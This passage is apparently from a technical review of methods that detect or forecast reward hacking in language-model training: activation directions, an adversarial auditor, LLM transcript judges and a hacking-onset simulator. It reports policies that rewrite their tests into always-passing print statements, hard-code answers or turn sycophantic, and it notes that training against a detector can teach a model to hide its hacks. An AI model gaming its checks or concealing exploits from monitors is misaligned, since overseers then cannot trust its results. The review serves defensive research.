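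Using the detector to select training data gave better evidence of its value. Wang and colleagues sampled responses to the training problems from a policy saved before hacking became dominant, then fine-tuned that policy on the correct responses that the detector rated as clean. On mathematics, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when the truncation test selected the responses and 32.0% with random selection. On code, it rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while the other two methods lowered it to between 15% and 16%. Training without the loophole reached 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on code, so filtering recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

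The computation may be too slow for routine use. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so processing 1,000 responses one after another would take about 47 hours.

### A shortcut direction in the policy's activations

Reading the policy's activations avoids the gradient calculation. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested this approach on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that could rewrite the function that tested their programs. At first the models wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They then went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded on these problems, and later replaced the tests with print statements that always passed.

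To build the detector, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as taking a shortcut. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because a metric rewards closures, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. They recorded the policy's activations at the last token of each sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. The shortcut direction *d* is the average difference over 60 pairs:

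$$d=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>* is the activation vector for the shortcut sentence in pair *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>* is the vector for its partner. A response's suspicion score is the dot product of its activations with *d*. If *d* were (2, 0), a response with activations (2.5, 4) would score 5, and one with activations (1, 4) would score 2.

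This method needs sentence pairs instead of labelled hacks, although a developer still needs some known clean outputs to set a threshold. A few known hacks also help to check that the concept is relevant. Wu and Tang built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, and both tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

The shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The average shortcut score stayed stable in a run where the policy could not rewrite the tests, so continued training alone did not raise it.

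However, a simple search for a rewritten test function would also find these hacks. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain information about shortcuts, but not that the detector finds exploits a rule would miss.

Wu and Tang also used the score to reduce the reward of suspicious responses during training. On test problems where rewriting was possible, one model, Phi-4-mini, had a hack rate of 99.9% after ordinary training, 24.9% with this score-based penalty and 31.6% with a penalty based on Claude 4.5 Haiku's verdicts. With rewriting disabled, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems after ordinary training, 12.0% with the score-based penalty and 8.1% with the Claude-based penalty.

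Wu and Tang describe computing the penalty's score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. These activations are identical for every response to the same prompt, so a score computed this way cannot distinguish an honest response from a hack on the same problem. It is unclear whether the implementation matches this description, and anyone reproducing the method may want to check the code.

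### An auditor trained against a policy that seeks reward errors

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on exploits that a second model, called the hacker, found. The hacker learns through PPO to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, called the auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's last activations before the score and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

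The auditor's genuine examples are preferred responses from the reward model's preference data, which the researchers also checked with measures specific to each task. Choosing the bad examples is harder, since some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good. Beigi and colleagues rank them by

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

*G* is the hacker's reward minus the preferred response's reward, divided by the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. *C* compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's activations with the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's. It is 1 if the two directions are the same.

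Suppose the rejected, preferred and hacker's responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, so *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.9, the hacker's response resembles a better version of the preferred one, and *S* is only 0.2. If *C* is 0.2, its high reward comes from some other change, and *S* is 1.6. The response is then a much better example of an exploit.

Training must keep the auditor and the hacker balanced, as with the discriminator in the live chord system. Beigi and colleagues first update the auditor at fixed intervals, then only when the hacker's responses often pass as genuine. They also keep earlier exploits that the auditor missed, so that it does not forget them.

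The auditor's average AUROC across sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests was 0.82, compared with 0.74 when every response from the hacker served as a bad example. Ranking by *G* alone gave 0.78, so about half of the improvement came from selecting responses with excess reward.

They also compared scoring methods on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards:

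| Scorer | Average for genuine responses | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's final score hardly distinguished the two groups, although its activations contained enough information for the auditor to do so.

In an analysis of high-reward responses, the auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits, depending on the task. These rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 for sycophancy (0.932 × 0.914) and about 0.89 for the other two tasks. The average AUROC of 0.82 must therefore come from a different test, and the responses in this analysis were probably easier to classify.

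During training, Beigi and colleagues multiply the reward by the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, raised to a power of 2 or 3. With a power of 2, an average genuine response keeps 79% of its reward and an average exploit keeps 4%. The rule only makes sense for positive rewards, because if a suspicious response had a reward of −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this training produced a sycophancy rate of 36.4%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary PPO and 43.7% for PPO with the InfoRM reward model. The corresponding rates of cheating on code were 18.4%, 56.9% and 36.1%. The model also solved slightly more programming problems than the one trained with ordinary PPO (38.4% against 37.1%), so it did not avoid cheating by giving up on the tasks.

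An auditor trained on one kind of exploit may not detect another. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's task, but the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from code. Beigi and colleagues also note that other methods may be needed when the preference data are flawed, because the auditor's standard for good responses comes from those data.

### Language models that judge transcripts

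Many developers cannot access a model's activations but can read its transcripts, which record the prompt, the response and any tool use. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models identify reward hacking from transcripts. A language model acting as a judge reads each transcript and returns a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100, with an alarm threshold of 50. The judge works without labelled examples, but a developer needs some to choose a sensible threshold.

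The benchmark combines 92,761 rows from eleven public data sets. Quan and colleagues tested the judges on 5,021 transcripts, about half of them hacks, from six of those data sets. The last two columns compare MALT and TRACE, which are collections of multi-turn tool use, with the other four.

| Judge | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
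| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

A sixth judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 0.960 but was not tested on MALT. The AUROC pools all the data sets, which can hide differences between them. When each data set counts equally, Qwen's AUROC is 0.943 and GPT-5 Nano's is 0.857.

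Even the best judges would raise many false alarms if hacks were rare. Gemini's accuracy and false alarm rate imply that it detected about 89% of the hacks. If it kept the same rates when 1% of outputs were hacks, about 29% of its alarms would be correct.

The four highest-scoring judges in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on transcripts of multi-turn tool use and missed many more hacks there. Quan and colleagues point out that these transcripts also differ from the others in length, task and type of exploit, so tool use may not be the cause. The test excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed about a quarter of MALT.

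Most of the hacks may be easier to recognise than those that arise in training. Only MALT and one other data set, which together supplied 15% of the transcripts, include hacks that a model produced without being told to cheat.

Judges can also perform badly when the text hides the exploit. In the gradient fingerprint study, a language model judge scored an F1 of about 10% on code when reading responses whose answers came from a hint. That study used a different judge and prompt, so the two results are not directly comparable.

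Changing the input had different effects on different judges. On a set of 800 transcripts, removing the policy's written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. When Qwen Flash first selected suspicious excerpts and then judged only those, the AUROC was 0.958. It dropped to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano selected the excerpts. A developer should therefore test the judge together with any filtering or summarising step.

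The gains from fine-tuning were uneven too. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five data sets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. AUROC improved on five of the six data sets, with the largest gain from 0.745 to 0.984, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of short tasks with flawed scoring rules. Training with reinforcement learning instead raised AUROC on that data set by 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

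Fine-tuning also made the judge more confident in some of its mistakes, so its probabilities became less reliable even though its ranking improved on average. A judge trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on other free-form responses but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. So a high score on familiar data is weak evidence that a judge will detect a new exploit.

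### Forecasting when hacking will dominate

Training against a detector can teach a model to hide its reward hacking, as Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) note in *SimHack*, citing earlier work by Baker and colleagues. *SimHack* instead forecasts when detectable hacking will become common under different training settings, so that a developer can choose safer settings in advance.

For each training prompt, the simulator starts with the probabilities that the policy's response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it samples responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities according to the rewards. Reinforcing a hack on one prompt can also make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the size of these effects to real training runs in which automatic checks had labelled every response.

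Here, the onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then used to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the settings was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs per setting were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies considerably between runs.

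Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings. Runs that never reach the threshold are assigned the last step as their onset, so hacking probably never became dominant in that setting. Excluding it, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training prompts and tested them in real runs. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four baseline orderings. Up to half of the policy's responses could already be hacks before the onset, although they describe the result as training 96.6% longer without hacking.

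The improvement also depends on the choice of baselines. One baseline put the prompts most prone to hacking first, and another started with easy prompts, which the experiments suggest can make hacking start earlier. The improvement over a random ordering alone could be smaller. Before hacking began, the chosen orderings produced 4.7% more correct solutions without hacking, in relative terms, so the delay did not impair learning of the task.

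The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total and each run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves computation when a developer wants to compare three or more settings. It can forecast only hacks that the automatic checks recognise. The study covered two simple loopholes, in which the policy could write its own test function or hard-code answers to the visible examples.

### What music and speech would require

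The experiments in this section used text, mathematics, logic problems and code, so their accuracy figures may not apply to music or speech. The table shows what each method would need for those domains.

| Method | What it would need for music or speech |
|---|---|
| Outliers in the reward model | An audio or music reward model with a compact representation, and normal examples from each style or voice, so that a rare genre does not count as a fault |
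| Energy loss | A baseline for the same prompts from the starting model, and a test of whether increases accompany faults that listeners hear |
| Gradient fingerprints | A model that gives probabilities to its tokens, and experts who listen to examples from each cluster and check that the clusters do not simply separate genres or speakers |
| Activation directions | Pairs of clips that differ in one fault, such as a lively and a flat reading of the same sentence, with control directions for loudness and tempo |
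| Adversarial auditor | Preference data, access to the reward model's activations, and listeners or an independent scorer to confirm that the hacker's outputs are faulty |
| Transcript judge | A model that can hear the audio, or a written score with enough detail to show the fault |
| Onset forecast | A clear definition of a hack, such as speech without an end token, and several labelled training runs |

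A judge that reads only a speech recogniser's transcript can't detect monotone delivery. A list of chord symbols would be enough to reveal a two-chord loop in the chord system's output.

Detectors that score one output at a time are poorly suited to detecting diversity collapse, because each accompaniment in a repetitive set may be ordinary by itself. Developers would still need to compare whole sets of outputs.

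Single-output detectors are better suited to faults such as mouth clicks or traces of singing in instrumental music. To detect singing, a developer could mix faint vocal sounds into real instrumental clips and average the difference in activations between the altered and original versions. The developer should then test the resulting direction on generated clips that listeners have labelled, since artificial traces may differ from those a policy produces. For faults with a quick and exact check, such as clips that run to the maximum length, this kind of detector would add work without much benefit.
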